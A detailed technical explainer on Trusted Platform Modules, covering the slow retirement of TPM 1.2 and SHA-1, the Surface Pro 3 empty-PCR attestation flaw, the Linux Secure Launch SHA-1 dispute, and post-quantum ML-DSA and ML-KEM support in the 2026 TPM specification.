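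Clearing the TPM destroys the keys that protect everything the owner has stored under it, and a TPM 2.0 can't load keys stored in the old format anyway. The owner has to create new keys, get new certificates for any attestation keys and seal the disk key again.

HP was more cautious about disk encryption, warning that owners had to decrypt the entire drive first, not just suspend BitLocker, or risk losing all the data on it. HP's tool stopped if it detected any of three encryption products, but it couldn't detect others. Someone also had to be physically present at each PC, which made converting a large fleet expensive.

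Even choosing the right file could be awkward, because HP supplied a separate file for each combination of old and new firmware and Windows did not show the full version number. For one common version, HP advised trying one file and, if it failed, using the other.

Dell's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Upgrade or Downgrade Process for Windows 10* warns that losing power during an update may damage the TPM, leaving the PC unusable and its data inaccessible.

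Some TPM 2.0 chips could also be converted back to TPM 1.2, so a company could buy a new PC with TPM 2.0 and still run it as a TPM 1.2 machine for Windows 7. HP's tool could switch a chip between versions up to 64 times, and Lenovo's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM1.2) or (TPM2.0)* gives a limit of 128 for one of its servers. Dell's systems released after 2019 do not allow this conversion.

Many owners who converted still couldn't move to Windows 11. Dell says PCs with sixth- or seventh-generation Intel processors remain ineligible whatever TPM they have. Converting gave those PCs better hash algorithms but didn't extend Microsoft's support for them.

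### Why most chips had no upgrade

Most of the billion-plus TPM 1.2 chips could not be converted to TPM 2.0. The simplest reason is age, since for about a decade after TPM 1.2 appeared in 2003, engineers had no finished successor to design for. They had little reason to build a low-cost chip with spare capacity for the extra algorithms and memory that TPM 2.0 needs.

Chips with hardware that could run TPM 2.0 did not always get an upgrade to it. Avnet, a distributor, described the hardware of Infineon's whole 2017 range as ready for both versions. But its summary lists a TPM 2.0 upgrade for the SLB 9660 and not for the SLB 9645, a TPM 1.2 chip that uses a connection common in embedded devices. For each chip, the maker had to decide whether a second set of firmware was worth writing, testing and certifying.

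The computer's manufacturer also had to support the update. Dell, for example, excluded its Precision Rack R7910 because customers chose the TPM when they ordered the machine and the TPM was built into the system board. Post-quantum upgrades of TPM 2.0 chips also depend on suitable hardware, firmware from the chip maker and a way to deliver that firmware.

### Where the twenty years went

The time from the 2005 attack to the end of general Windows 10 support divides into three stages:

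| Stage | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | 2005, attack on SHA-1 | March 2013, first published TPM 2.0 revision | 8 |
| Making it compulsory in new PCs | March 2013 | July 2016, Microsoft's rule for Windows 10 devices | 3 |
| Retiring the old PCs | July 2016 | October 2025, end of general Windows 10 support | 9 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

The extended programmes bring the total to 22 years for consumers and 23 for organisations, or 24 for the long-term editions.

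Microsoft's change of plan accounts for nearly 19 months of the second stage, from the abandoned date in January 2015 to the actual one. If Microsoft had kept the first date, another year and a half's worth of new PCs would have had TPM 2.0. Windows 10 support would not have ended any sooner, since it ended on the same day for every PC regardless of its TPM.

An earlier standard would have helped similarly. If TCG had finished TPM 2.0 in 2009, for example, PC makers could have switched years sooner, and few TPM 1.2 machines might have been left by 2025. But people who already owned TPM 1.2 PCs would still have used them until they wore out or lost support. A PC bought with a TPM 1.2 just before the 2016 rule was nine years old when general support ended. That is old for an office laptop but not unusual for a home PC.

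The end of support also only approximates when PCs were retired, because many were recycled long before that date and others can keep working after it. Equipment that doesn't run Windows has no comparable date. If a manufacturer builds a TPM 1.2 from Future Electronics' stock into an industrial controller in 2026, and a factory uses the controller for ten years, the chip will still be recording boots with SHA-1 in 2036, 31 years after the attack.

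## How long SHA-1 stayed in use on TPM 2.0 machines

TPM 2.0 allowed a PC to stop using SHA-1 but did not require it to. New TPMs had to support SHA-1 for years, and the firmware, the operating system and the verifier each kept using it until someone changed them.

### From required to forbidden

The first release of the PC Client profile required both SHA-1 and SHA-256. Later versions raised the minimum strength a little at a time, as the change history and comments in Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) show:

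| Profile version | Date | Changes to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | January 2015 | First release |
| 1.03 | May 2017 | AES with 256-bit keys becomes mandatory |
| 1.04 | February 2020 | SHA-384 and the elliptic curve P-384 become mandatory |
| 1.05 | By September 2021 | RSA with 3,072-bit keys becomes mandatory |
| 1.06 | 2024 | Triple DES becomes "Not Allowed" |
| 1.07 | 2026 | SHA-1 becomes "Not Allowed", SHA-512 becomes mandatory |

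Version 1.04 added SHA-384 without removing SHA-1, so a chip could meet the stricter profile and still have a working SHA-1 bank.

The 2025 document is a release candidate for version 1.07, dated 8 December. It labels each algorithm Mandatory, Recommended, Optional, Deprecated or Not Allowed. SHA-1 is labelled Not Allowed, with a comment that the change takes effect in version 1.07. The final version came out in 2026. Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), published on 27 August, corrects several entries in that version's table of algorithms but not the one for SHA-1, so the ban almost certainly carried over unchanged. According to the errata, any algorithm missing from the table counts as optional, so TCG couldn't have banned SHA-1 just by deleting its row.

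"Not Allowed" covers every use of the hash, including PCRs, signatures and key names. A chip that meets version 1.07 can't load a key whose name algorithm is SHA-1, or release a disk key whose policy refers to a SHA-1 bank. TPM 2.0 chips built to earlier profiles keep SHA-1 unless an update from the maker brings them up to version 1.07. Such an update must remove SHA-1, so owners will first have to replace any keys and policies that depend on it.

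TCG had removed SHA-1 from its certification requirements a few days before the release candidate. These requirements are set out in a protection profile, which a laboratory uses to evaluate a product's security under the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), published on 3 December, lists "Removal of SHA-1" in its change history, among the changes for deprecated features. It gives SHA-256 and SHA-384 as the hashes that a TPM offers for measurements and uses internally for authorisation, signing and key derivation. This change took SHA-1 out of the functions that a laboratory has to evaluate, but the ban on having it in the chip at all comes from profile 1.07.

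NIST disallowed SHA-1 for generating most digital signatures after 2013 but still allowed other uses. In December 2022 it announced that SHA-1 should be phased out completely by 31 December 2030. After that date, US federal agencies may not buy cryptographic modules that still use it.

TCG's ban came 21 years after the first attack on SHA-1 and nine years after the first real collision, but more than four years before NIST's deadline. Many PCs sold shortly before the ban will still be running in 2030 with a TPM that can compute SHA-1. Whether anyone still relies on SHA-1 by then depends on the software that uses the TPM.

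### The software around the chip

The PC's firmware has to measure each program into every active bank, so it needs code for each new hash algorithm unless it leaves the hashing to the TPM. It also has to tell the operating system which banks are active, and many PCs let the owner change the selection in the setup menu.

Some of the chip's permanent storage also depends on that selection. Versions 1.06 and later of the companion firmware profile allow a PC to record machine-specific details, such as serial numbers, in special storage areas that software extends like PCRs. The PC's maker creates these areas with the strongest hash among the active banks. The Trusted Computing Group warns that the maker may have to set them up again if a firmware update adds a hash or the owner changes the banks. An owner can't easily arrange this for a PC that left the factory years ago.

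**The event log.** The original log format had a fixed 20-byte field for a SHA-1 digest, so it couldn't describe a SHA-256 bank at all. The newer format, often called crypto-agile, has a list of digests, each preceded by its algorithm identifier. This is the size of one entry on a machine with two active banks:

| Field | Older format, bytes | Newer format, bytes |
|---|---|---|
| PCR number | 4 | 4 |
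| Type of event | 4 | 4 |
| Number of digests | | 4 |
| SHA-1 digest | 20 | 22, with identifier |
| SHA-256 digest | | 34, with identifier |
| Length of the description | 4 | 4 |
| **Total before the description** | **32** | **72** |

Firmware can offer the log in both formats. The first entry of the newer log, which contains the table of algorithms and digest lengths in its description field, is in the old format, so a program written for that format can read this entry but not the rest. A verifier that supports only the old format can check only the SHA-1 bank, even if the TPM has a SHA-256 record of the same boot.

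Windows uses the SHA-256 bank but falls back to SHA-1 if the firmware doesn't support SHA-256 or the log lacks SHA-256 entries for the boot. The fallback keeps disk encryption and attestation working on PCs with incomplete firmware, but a PC with a TPM 2.0 and a current version of Windows may still depend on SHA-1 without its owner noticing.

If the owner turns off the SHA-1 bank while a disk encryption key is still sealed to it, the TPM can no longer check the key's policy and won't release the key, so the user must enter a recovery key at the next start. Microsoft tells administrators to suspend BitLocker before they switch banks. This is a small task on one laptop, but having to do it across a large company is a reason to leave the SHA-1 bank on.

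A verifier needs reference values under the new hash for every approved version of every program it checks. It can't calculate them from the old SHA-1 values, so somebody has to hash the original files again or get new values from each software maker.

TPM 1.2 machines can report only SHA-1, so an operator with both generations of chip must still accept it from some machines. If the verifier accepts SHA-1 from every machine, a compromised TPM 2.0 machine can pass as a TPM 1.2 machine. The verifier therefore has to get each machine's TPM version from a source the machine can't alter, such as the endorsement certificate, which normally states it.

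### An active bank that the firmware left empty

In October 2021 Microsoft disclosed CVE-2021-42299, a flaw in the firmware of its 2014 tablet, the Surface Pro 3. Chris Fenner, an engineer at Google, had found that when the SHA-1 and SHA-256 banks were both active, some versions of the firmware recorded boot measurements only in the SHA-1 bank. The PCRs in the SHA-256 bank therefore still had their starting values when the operating system took over.

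An empty PCR is dangerous because anyone who can send commands to the TPM can extend it. Normally, when an attacker gains control after the boot, the PCRs already include a measurement of the bad software, which can't be reversed. On an affected tablet, the attacker could extend the empty PCRs with the measurements of a healthy boot, giving them the same values as a healthy tablet's. The TPM would then sign a genuine quote of these false measurements, which would pass all of a verifier's usual checks.

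An attacker needed physical access to the tablet or a user's credentials, which limited the attack's practical reach. Microsoft said that newer Surface models weren't affected, though other makers' devices with similar firmware might be. The tablet's TPM had done what the specification requires when firmware sends no digest for a bank.

Only the SHA-1 bank on this tablet held the real record of the boot. An attacker could deceive a verifier through the SHA-256 bank with a few ordinary commands, without breaking a hash, whereas doing so through the SHA-1 bank would have required at least a collision prepared in advance. A verifier that had moved to the stronger hash was therefore worse off than one that still checked SHA-1.

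Firmware that can't fill a bank has two safe ways to deal with it. It can remove the bank's registers with the allocation command, or it can "cap" them, which means extending each one with a fixed value that marks the bank as unusable:

| Bank when the operating system starts | Can later software fake a healthy boot in it? | Can a verifier use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filled by the firmware | Not without breaking the hash | Yes |
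| Capped | Not without breaking the hash | No |
| No registers | No | No |
| Active but empty | Yes | Only at the risk of being deceived |

The Linux kernel's TPM driver originally extended only the SHA-1 bank. In 2017 its developers made it extend every active bank, because an attacker could otherwise put false measurements into an unused bank and have the TPM quote them. But the rest of the kernel still gave the driver only a SHA-1 digest, so the driver padded it with zeros to the length each bank needed.

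The padding kept an attacker from finding the register empty, but two programs with the same SHA-1 hash still had the same padded hash and so produced the same value in the SHA-256 bank. The Linux kernel's system for measuring files at runtime began sending each bank a digest computed with that bank's own algorithm only in 2020. Until then, a verifier that checked those measurements in the SHA-256 bank was still relying on SHA-1 to tell one program from another.

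Having several active banks can make attestation stronger or weaker, depending on the verifier's rule. If a verifier accepts a machine when any one bank matches the expected values, an attacker has to defeat only the weakest bank, and an empty bank is the weakest of all. Requiring every active bank to match forces the attacker to defeat all of them together, which is at least as hard as defeating the strongest bank that the firmware fills properly. This stricter rule would have caught a forged quote from the Surface Pro 3, because the attacker couldn't remove the true measurements from the SHA-1 bank. Although it would also have rejected healthy tablets with the faulty firmware, those rejections would have exposed the fault.

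Profile 1.07 makes this a concern again. According to Trusted Computing Group, a TPM that can run several banks at once has to enable both SHA-256 and SHA-384 by default. If a PC maker pairs such a chip with older firmware that fills only the SHA-256 bank and doesn't cap or remove the SHA-384 bank, the latter will be empty in the same way. A chip with room for only one bank has to start with SHA-384, so software written only for SHA-256 would have no usable bank until the firmware changed the allocation.

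### The dispute over Secure Launch

In early 2026, Linux developers had to decide whether Secure Launch, a proposed kernel feature, should still support SHA-1. Secure Launch starts a new chain of measurements after the firmware has finished. A special processor instruction resets PCRs 17 to 22, and the processor then records in them a measurement of the code that runs next, so a verifier has to trust much less of what happened earlier in the boot. Intel calls its version of this mechanism Trusted Execution Technology (TXT).

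The argument had begun in May 2024, when Daniel Smith wrote in a patch description, "For better or worse, Secure Launch needs SHA-1 and SHA-256." He explained that the firmware sets which banks are active, and users often can't change this. Even if developers preferred SHA-256, the kernel would need SHA-1 to read the existing log and cap the SHA-1 registers.

Other developers asked why Smith didn't at least prefer SHA-256. Eric Biederman suggested a version of SHA-1, like the one in the version-control program Git, that detects inputs made with the known collision attacks. Smith answered that improving the kernel's SHA-1 was beyond the scope of his project. Thomas Gleixner, a maintainer of the kernel's code for Intel and AMD processors, replied that anyone who wants "secure" code merged should care whether its hash is broken, and that maintainers could reject the patch on technical grounds.

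In November 2024 Andy Lutomirski proposed a way to leave SHA-1 out of this code. The kernel would hash the data with SHA-384 and perhaps other strong functions, join the digests, and pass the result to the TPM command that hashes its input for every active bank. The TPM would update the SHA-1 bank itself. This would also make the insider's attack harder, because the chip would apply SHA-1 to a short string of other hashes, whose bytes an attacker can't choose freely. But TPM 1.2 doesn't have this command, so the proposal wouldn't have helped people with the older chips.

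The discussion went on until mid-December 2024. The thread then lay quiet until 20 February 2026, when Ard Biesheuvel, who maintains the kernel's code for starting from modern PC firmware, came back to it after trying out the patches. Smith had argued that Intel's specification made SHA-1 necessary. Biesheuvel read it differently:

- Intel's specification had dropped TPM 1.2 in 2023, and the project's own version of the GRUB boot loader didn't support that chip either.
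- With a TPM 2.0, Intel supported SHA-1 only if the TPM had no other hash.
- The proposed kernel code didn't measure anything into active SHA-384 or SM3 banks. It capped them with a made-up digest, a 1 followed by zeros.

The last point weakened one of Smith's reasons for including SHA-1, because if the kernel could cap a SHA-384 bank without being able to compute SHA-384, it could do the same for a SHA-1 bank. Biesheuvel expected the code to be in a long-term release of Linux by 2027 and objected to merging a new feature that was "basically obsolete on day 1".

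Andrew Cooper, a developer of the Xen hypervisor, defended the patch three days later. He said the project already had users, who were running it as unofficial kernel changes and wanted to stop, and that makers still fully supported hardware from 2023. He added that Intel's specification didn't bind PC makers or AMD, whose processors the project also meant to support, and that the TPM specification made SHA-1 mandatory. He also questioned what refusing SHA-1 would gain, since the patch reused a library the kernel already had. Leaving the patch out would make the kernel slightly smaller but no simpler, and Secure Launch would fail on some machines still in support.

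The draft of profile 1.07 had banned SHA-1 two months before Cooper wrote, which weakened his appeal to the TPM specification, but his argument about existing machines didn't depend on the specification.

In his reply the next day, Biesheuvel asked the developers to say openly that SHA-1 was there for existing users, not to comply with Intel's specification. He doubted that many three-year-old machines had shipped with a TPM 1.2, or that their owners would move to a new kernel. He didn't object to the code changes themselves, but he worried about having to support them long after anyone made real use of them, and about getting a bug report from the last TPM 1.2 user when he had no machine to reproduce it on. He also asked why the code capped SHA-384 banks instead of measuring into them properly.

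Capping those banks was safe in that it left no empty register for an attacker to fill. But Secure Launch would have supported attestation for operators who accepted SHA-1 and not for those whose rules required SHA-384. Since the feature was meant to make measurements more trustworthy, excluding the stricter operators was a stronger objection than the presence of SHA-1.

Ross Philipson posted the next version of the patches on 15 May 2026. It kept SHA-1 and addressed the objection about SHA-384. His list of changes included support for extending SHA-384 and SHA-512 banks. Smith explained that if the firmware enables those banks, the launch will now use them and the kernel will measure its configuration into them as early as possible.

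Smith's new description of the SHA-1 patch still relies on Intel's guide. He reads the guide as allowing a system to use SHA-1 and SHA-2 together and requiring Secure Launch to record measurements under every hash in the launch configuration. That conflicts with Biesheuvel's reading, and the description doesn't mention existing users, the reason Cooper had given. Smith leaves the choice to whoever checks the measurements, who can ignore the SHA-1 bank or cap it and record that in the log. On PCs whose setup menu allows it, the owner can also turn the bank off, and then neither TXT nor Secure Launch will use it.

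The series of 38 patches, written for Linux 7.0, was still a proposal at that point. If the maintainers accept it in this form, distributions that adopt a long-term release with Secure Launch will be maintaining new SHA-1 code for years after TCG banned the hash from new TPMs.

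## Post-quantum signatures in the 2026 TPM specification

The designers of TPM 2.0 gave every algorithm an identifier so that they could add new ones without redesigning the chip. Post-quantum signatures were harder to add than longer hashes and keys, which fitted in easily because they worked much like earlier ones.

In August 2024 NIST published standards for the post-quantum schemes ML-DSA, which makes signatures, and ML-KEM, which lets two parties establish a shared secret key. Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), dated 22 March, announced version 185 of the TPM 2.0 library, which supports both schemes.

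TPM 2.0 needed more than new algorithm identifiers to support post-quantum signatures. Three new identifiers and a few new fields let it describe post-quantum keys, store them and attach policies to them. But its signing command required a finished hash, which ML-DSA in its standard form doesn't use, so TCG had to add new commands. The new keys and signatures are also so large that many chips need bigger buffers and more permanent storage.

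### What a PC's TPM must support

PC Client profile 1.07 turns part of version 185 into requirements for PCs. The Trusted Computing Group's release candidate for the profile, the same draft that banned SHA-1, sets these:

| Purpose | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum signatures | ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87 | Both, and ML-DSA-44 |
| Post-quantum key establishment | ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024 | Both, and ML-KEM-512 |
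| Conventional public-key algorithms | RSA-3072 and the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384 | |

The digits 6 and 5 in ML-DSA-65 are the dimensions of a matrix used in the scheme. NIST intends ML-DSA-65 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 192-bit key, and ML-DSA-87 about as hard as AES with a 256-bit key.

Makers may choose which version of ML-DSA to support, so a TPM with only ML-DSA-65 and another with only ML-DSA-87 can both meet the profile and have no post-quantum signature in common. A verifier that checks machines from several makers therefore needs to support both. Buyers for US national security systems need ML-DSA-87 and ML-KEM-1024, because the National Security Agency's CNSA 2.0 rules call for them.

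The published profile recommended "ML-DSA-44, ML-DSA-65, or ML-DSA-87", which a maker could have read as permission to support only ML-DSA-44, the weakest of the three. The Trusted Computing Group corrected "or" to "and" in July 2026.

The profile also requires a maker that installs endorsement certificates at the factory to include at least one for a conventional key, either RSA-3072 or P-384, and one for an ML-KEM key. According to TCG's announcement, an ML-KEM endorsement key protects secrets even if an adversary records the encrypted traffic now to decrypt it later.

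If the maker signs its certificates with ECDSA, an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge one for a fake TPM, even if the certificates contain ML-KEM keys. The draft profile advises makers to consider the strength and family of the algorithms in their certificate authority. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* refers readers to a separate specification for what the certificates must contain.

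### What carried over from the 2013 design

wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a firmware TPM that the cryptography company wolfSSL built to version 185. It lists the new identifiers as 00A0 for ML-KEM, 00A1 for ML-DSA and 00A2 for Hash-ML-DSA, a variant that signs a hash of the message.

**Key templates.** The template for an ML-DSA key starts with the same four fields as any other: the key type, name algorithm, attributes and policy. It then has two fields for its algorithm, according to wolfSSL's *TPMS_MLDSA_PARMS*, while an elliptic-curve key has five. The two are the parameter set (44, 65 or 87) and a flag for an option called external mu. The public key comes last, in a sized buffer as before. The whole template takes about 2,600 bytes for ML-DSA-87, compared with 120 for a P-384 key.

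A key's name contains only a hash of its public description, so the name doesn't get longer when the key does, and nothing that refers to a key by name needed a new format. Policies and PCRs are also hashes. A disk key sealed under a SHA-256 policy doesn't need replacing just because the TPM gains ML-DSA.

The ML-DSA-87 private key used for signing is 4,896 bytes long. ML-DSA's key generation computes both this key and the public key from a random 32-byte seed, so a TPM can store the seed and recompute the private key whenever it needs it. Citing the library specification, wolfSSL gives the size of a stored private key as 32 bytes for ML-DSA and 64 bytes for ML-KEM.

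This saving requires a little extra time, because the chip must derive the key from its seed whenever the key is needed. Ounsworth (2024), in *PQC*, a talk for developers of embedded security hardware, called the computation fast enough to repeat at every use. Deriving the key anew also guards against tampering, since a freshly derived key is certain to be well formed.

ML-DSA primary keys fit the existing key-derivation method especially well. In wolfSSL's implementation, the function that derives RSA and elliptic-curve primary keys from the chip's seed also uses the label MLDSA to produce the 32 bytes that start ML-DSA key generation.

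The chips in recent PCs also had long enough primary seeds. ML-DSA-87 needs a 512-bit seed, as does 256-bit AES, which the PC profile has required since 2017.

A TPM derives multiple primary keys from a single master seed. In December 2024 Ounsworth warned that devices that do this could not comply with NIST's two standards as they stood, although NIST was considering allowing the practice with safeguards. A maker that wants US government certification for post-quantum primary keys therefore depends on NIST's later guidance.

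### Why the old signing command didn't work

With RSA or ECDSA, hashing the message and signing the hash are separate steps, so software can hash a large file on the main processor and send the TPM only the 32- or 48-byte digest. TPM2_Sign, the original signing command in TPM 2.0, takes this digest as input.

ML-DSA in its standard form, called pure ML-DSA, starts from the message. The signer computes a 64-byte value, μ (mu), as follows:

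`tr = SHAKE256(public key)`

`μ = SHAKE256(tr ‖ 0 ‖ length of context ‖ context ‖ message)`

SHAKE256 is a hash function that can produce output of any length, here always 64 bytes. The context is an optional string that identifies the signature's purpose. The rest of the signing procedure uses μ instead of the message.

An ordinary SHA-256 digest can't take the place of μ, because μ depends on the signer's public key. If software sent a file's SHA-256 digest to a pure ML-DSA key as the message, the resulting signature would be valid for those 32 bytes but not for the file, so a verifier checking it against the file would reject it.

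Including the public key also makes collisions less useful, since an attacker has to search for a new one for each key. Ounsworth remarked that nobody would have panicked over SHA-1 if RSA and ECDSA had worked this way, but that goes too far. An attacker targeting one signer could still have used that signer's public key to prepare two colliding documents. Including the key also wouldn't have helped with boot measurements, where two programs collide before anyone signs anything.

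### The new commands

Version 185 adds eight commands for post-quantum algorithms, and profile 1.07 makes all eight mandatory:

| Command | Purpose |
|---|---|
| TPM2_SignSequenceStart | Prepare to sign a message |
| TPM2_SignSequenceComplete | Receive the message, or the last part of it, and return the signature |
| TPM2_VerifySequenceStart | Prepare to check a signature on a message |
| TPM2_VerifySequenceComplete | Receive the signature and check it |
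| TPM2_SignDigest | Sign a finished digest (replaces TPM2_Sign) |
| TPM2_VerifyDigestSignature | Check a signature on a digest (replaces TPM2_VerifySignature) |
| TPM2_Encapsulate | Create a shared secret from an ML-KEM public key |
| TPM2_Decapsulate | Recover the shared secret with the private key |

TCG has deprecated TPM2_Sign and TPM2_VerifySignature, but a PC's TPM must still support them, so existing software for RSA and ECDSA keeps working. Software can move from P-256 to P-384 by changing the identifier in a template, but existing software can't use pure ML-DSA until someone rewrites it for the new commands.

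Both verification commands return a ticket when the TPM accepts a signature. The ticket is a short proof that the TPM has verified the signature, and only the same TPM can check it. Tickets already let an owner authorise new policies with a signing key, so that key can now be a post-quantum one.

**Long messages.** Published accounts differ on whether software can send a long message to the TPM in pieces for a pure ML-DSA signature. TCG's announcement describes signing and verifying "messages of arbitrary size", and wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Prepares for the Post Quantum Era*, written from a draft, calls the commands streaming interfaces. wolfSSL's later account of its finished code is more precise, citing part 3 of the library specification for signing a pure ML-DSA message whole (section 17.5) and verifying one as a stream (section 20.3). The company's tests follow the same division and stream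 messages for signing only with Hash-ML-DSA.

The later account is better evidence than a press release or a description of a draft. A TPM can verify a pure ML-DSA signature on a message of any length, but it can produce one only for a message that fits in a single command.

ML-DSA itself doesn't require this limit, because it uses the message only to compute μ, and SHAKE256 can take its input in pieces. But EdDSA, another signature scheme, has to process the whole message twice, which a chip can't do if it has no room to store the message. TCG may have wanted one rule for all schemes that sign whole messages.

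Many existing TPMs accept at most 1,024 bytes of data in one command. That is enough for the short string a computer signs when it opens a TLS connection, but not for a certificate request, which the owner of a new key signs and which contains the public key. Even the smallest ML-DSA public key takes 1,312 bytes. If a manufacturer added ML-DSA without raising the limit, the chip couldn't sign a certificate request for its own ML-DSA key in the usual way.

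### Hash-ML-DSA and external mu

There are two ways around the limit on message length. Hash-ML-DSA hashes the message with an ordinary function such as SHA-384 and then computes μ from the result:

`μ = SHAKE256(tr ‖ 1 ‖ length of context ‖ context ‖ hash identifier ‖ hash of message)`

This suits how TPMs already worked. The key's description includes a hash identifier, as wolfSSL's *TPMS_HASH_MLDSA_PARMS* shows, and TPM2_SignDigest accepts the finished digest. Because Hash-ML-DSA uses a 1 in place of the 0, a verifier written for pure ML-DSA rejects its signatures.

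The owner has to choose between pure ML-DSA and Hash-ML-DSA when creating the key, since each has its own key type. The choice also affects certificates, because the Internet Engineering Task Force's *ML-DSA in Certificates* (2025), a draft later published as RFC 9881, covers only the pure form. Pure ML-DSA gets protection against collisions from hashing the public key first. Hash-ML-DSA lacks this protection, because two messages with the same SHA-384 hash would collide for every signer.

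With external mu, software outside the TPM computes μ from only the message and the public key, and the TPM completes the signature. The result is an ordinary pure ML-DSA signature, so a verifier can't tell that μ was computed outside the TPM. *EVP_MD-ML-DSA-MU* documents a function in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, that can compute μ on the main processor.

| | Pure ML-DSA | Pure ML-DSA with external mu | Hash-ML-DSA |
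|---|---|---|---|
| What the TPM receives | The whole message | 64 bytes | A digest, or the message in pieces |
| Longest message it can sign | What fits in one command | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| Signature format | Pure | Pure | Hash-ML-DSA |
| Required by profile 1.07 | Yes | No | No |

Attestation keys are restricted, so the TPM must not use them to sign outside data that starts with its own four-byte tag. With external mu, the TPM can't check for the tag because it receives a 64-byte hash computed elsewhere instead of the message. An attestation key should therefore have its external-mu flag set to "no". The flag is part of the key's public description, so it affects the key's name, and a certificate authority can check it before certifying the key.

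The Trusted Computing Group states in its errata that external mu is optional, although the wording of the profile's table entry for TPM2_SignDigest could suggest that it is mandatory. Software can query the TPM to find out which parameter sets and options it supports.

Since Hash-ML-DSA is optional too, a TPM can meet profile 1.07 without being able to sign a long message directly with ML-DSA. On such a chip, TPM2_SignDigest works only with conventional keys. An application can still hash a file itself and have the TPM sign the hash as a short message, but anyone who checks the signature has to know to hash the file first.

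### Replacing encryption with encapsulation

With RSA, a certificate authority can choose a secret and encrypt it under the endorsement key. With ML-KEM, the sender runs an operation called encapsulation on the public key, which produces a new 32-byte secret and a ciphertext, so the sender can't choose the secret. The holder of the private key decapsulates the ciphertext to recover the same secret.

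TPM 2.0 was better suited to ML-KEM than to ML-DSA. Its credential challenge already used the endorsement key only to deliver a seed, from which both sides derived a symmetric key and an HMAC key. Like ML-KEM, an elliptic-curve endorsement key can't encrypt a chosen secret, so the design had to allow for a seed produced by the key exchange. With ML-KEM, the shared secret can serve as that seed, and the authority encrypts its challenge as before. wolfSSL's tests include this kind of seed transfer. The profile keeps the two existing challenge commands, TPM2_MakeCredential and TPM2_ActivateCredential.

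The new commands TPM2_Encapsulate and TPM2_Decapsulate make the same mechanism available to other software. The library also lets them use elliptic-curve keys, and wolfSSL's version supports this, but according to the errata a PC's TPM needs to support them only for ML-KEM.

### Keys and signatures in bytes

The draft profile lists the sizes of all the ML-DSA and ML-KEM objects so that developers can plan for them. ECDSA with P-384 is included here for comparison:

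| Scheme | Public key | Private key, expanded | Private key, as a seed | Signature or ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 48 | | 96 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,560 | 32 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 4,032 | 32 | 3,309 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,896 | 32 | 4,627 |
| ML-KEM-512 | 800 | 1,632 | 64 | 768 |
| ML-KEM-768 | 1,184 | 2,400 | 64 | 1,088 |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,568 | 3,168 | 64 | 1,568 |

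An ML-DSA-65 signature is 34 times as long as a P-384 signature, and an ML-DSA-87 signature is 48 times as long. Seeds keep the private keys small, but signatures and public keys can't be shortened this way and have to leave the chip in full.

**Command buffers.** A common size for a TPM's command and response buffer is 4,096 bytes. An ML-DSA-87 signature alone exceeds that by 531 bytes. wolfSSL's firmware TPM uses an 8,192-byte buffer if the builder includes either ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. The company says that neither signature fits into 4,096 bytes along with the TPM's headers, but an ML-DSA-65 signature should fit, since it leaves 787 bytes for them.

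The connection between the processor and the TPM can also limit the size of commands and replies. One of the two standard interfaces, the Command Response Buffer, passes each command and reply through a block of shared memory. TCG extended it in profile 1.07 to transfer more data. A command can be too long if, for example, a policy requires a fresh signature from another device. Software has to send that signature to the TPM, and an ML-DSA-87 signature needs the larger buffer.

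**Working memory.** The draft profile requires room for three loaded keys or similar objects, even when two of them are ML-DSA keys of the largest size the chip supports. Two expanded ML-DSA-87 key pairs take 14,976 bytes. Keeping only their seeds and public keys in memory takes 5,248 bytes, plus temporary space to expand one key while the chip signs.

**Certificates.** A TPM's permanent memory contains numbered storage areas called NV indexes, in which the maker or owner can keep certificates and other data. The draft profile requires a chip to allow a single area of at least 8,500 bytes. TCG chose that size for a certificate with an ML-KEM-1024 key and an ML-DSA-87 signature. It estimates an application's certificate of this kind at 8,000 bytes:

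| Part of the certificate | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Standard fields | 1,100 |
| Application's own data | 705 |
| ML-KEM-1024 public key | 1,568 |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | 4,627 |
| **Total** | **8,000** |

A certificate for an ML-DSA-87 attestation key is larger because the public key takes 2,592 bytes. Without application data, the certificate is about 8,319 bytes and just fits in the minimum slot. Adding 705 bytes of application data brings it to 9,024 bytes, which is too large. The owner can keep the certificate on disk instead, since it contains no secrets and any change would invalidate its signature.

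The draft also sets a minimum of 11,026 bytes for all these storage areas together, not counting endorsement certificates the maker installs. One 8,000-byte certificate takes up nearly three-quarters of that, and a second wouldn't fit. Reading a certificate is also slow, because a TPM may limit each read to 512 bytes, so software may need 16 commands to get all 8,000.

**Permanent keys.** A separate minimum of 6,896 bytes covers keys that stay in the chip. Here the post-quantum algorithms are hardly a burden. In TCG's sample calculation, three ML-KEM keys and two ML-DSA keys take 256 bytes altogether, while two RSA-3072 keys take 6,144. (The sample counts 3,072 bytes for each RSA key, which looks like its length in bits. The modulus of such a key takes 384 bytes, and one of its primes another 192.)

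### Sending a signature over a slow bus

Discrete TPMs usually connect to the rest of the computer over a serial bus. On I2C, a simple two-wire bus common in embedded devices, each byte takes nine clock cycles: eight for the data and one for the receiver's acknowledgement. At 400 kHz, a common speed, an ML-DSA-87 signature takes

`4,627 × 9 ÷ 400,000 = 0.104 seconds`

An ML-DSA-65 signature takes 0.074 seconds to transfer, and a P-384 signature takes 0.002 seconds. Actual transfers take somewhat longer because the processor also has to send addresses and poll the chip to see whether the reply is ready. On SPI, the faster bus used in most PCs, an ML-DSA-87 signature would take under 4 milliseconds at 10 MHz.

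A tenth of a second could matter to a device that signs something for every new connection or must finish several signatures before it starts, but it makes no difference to a router that an operator checks once an hour.

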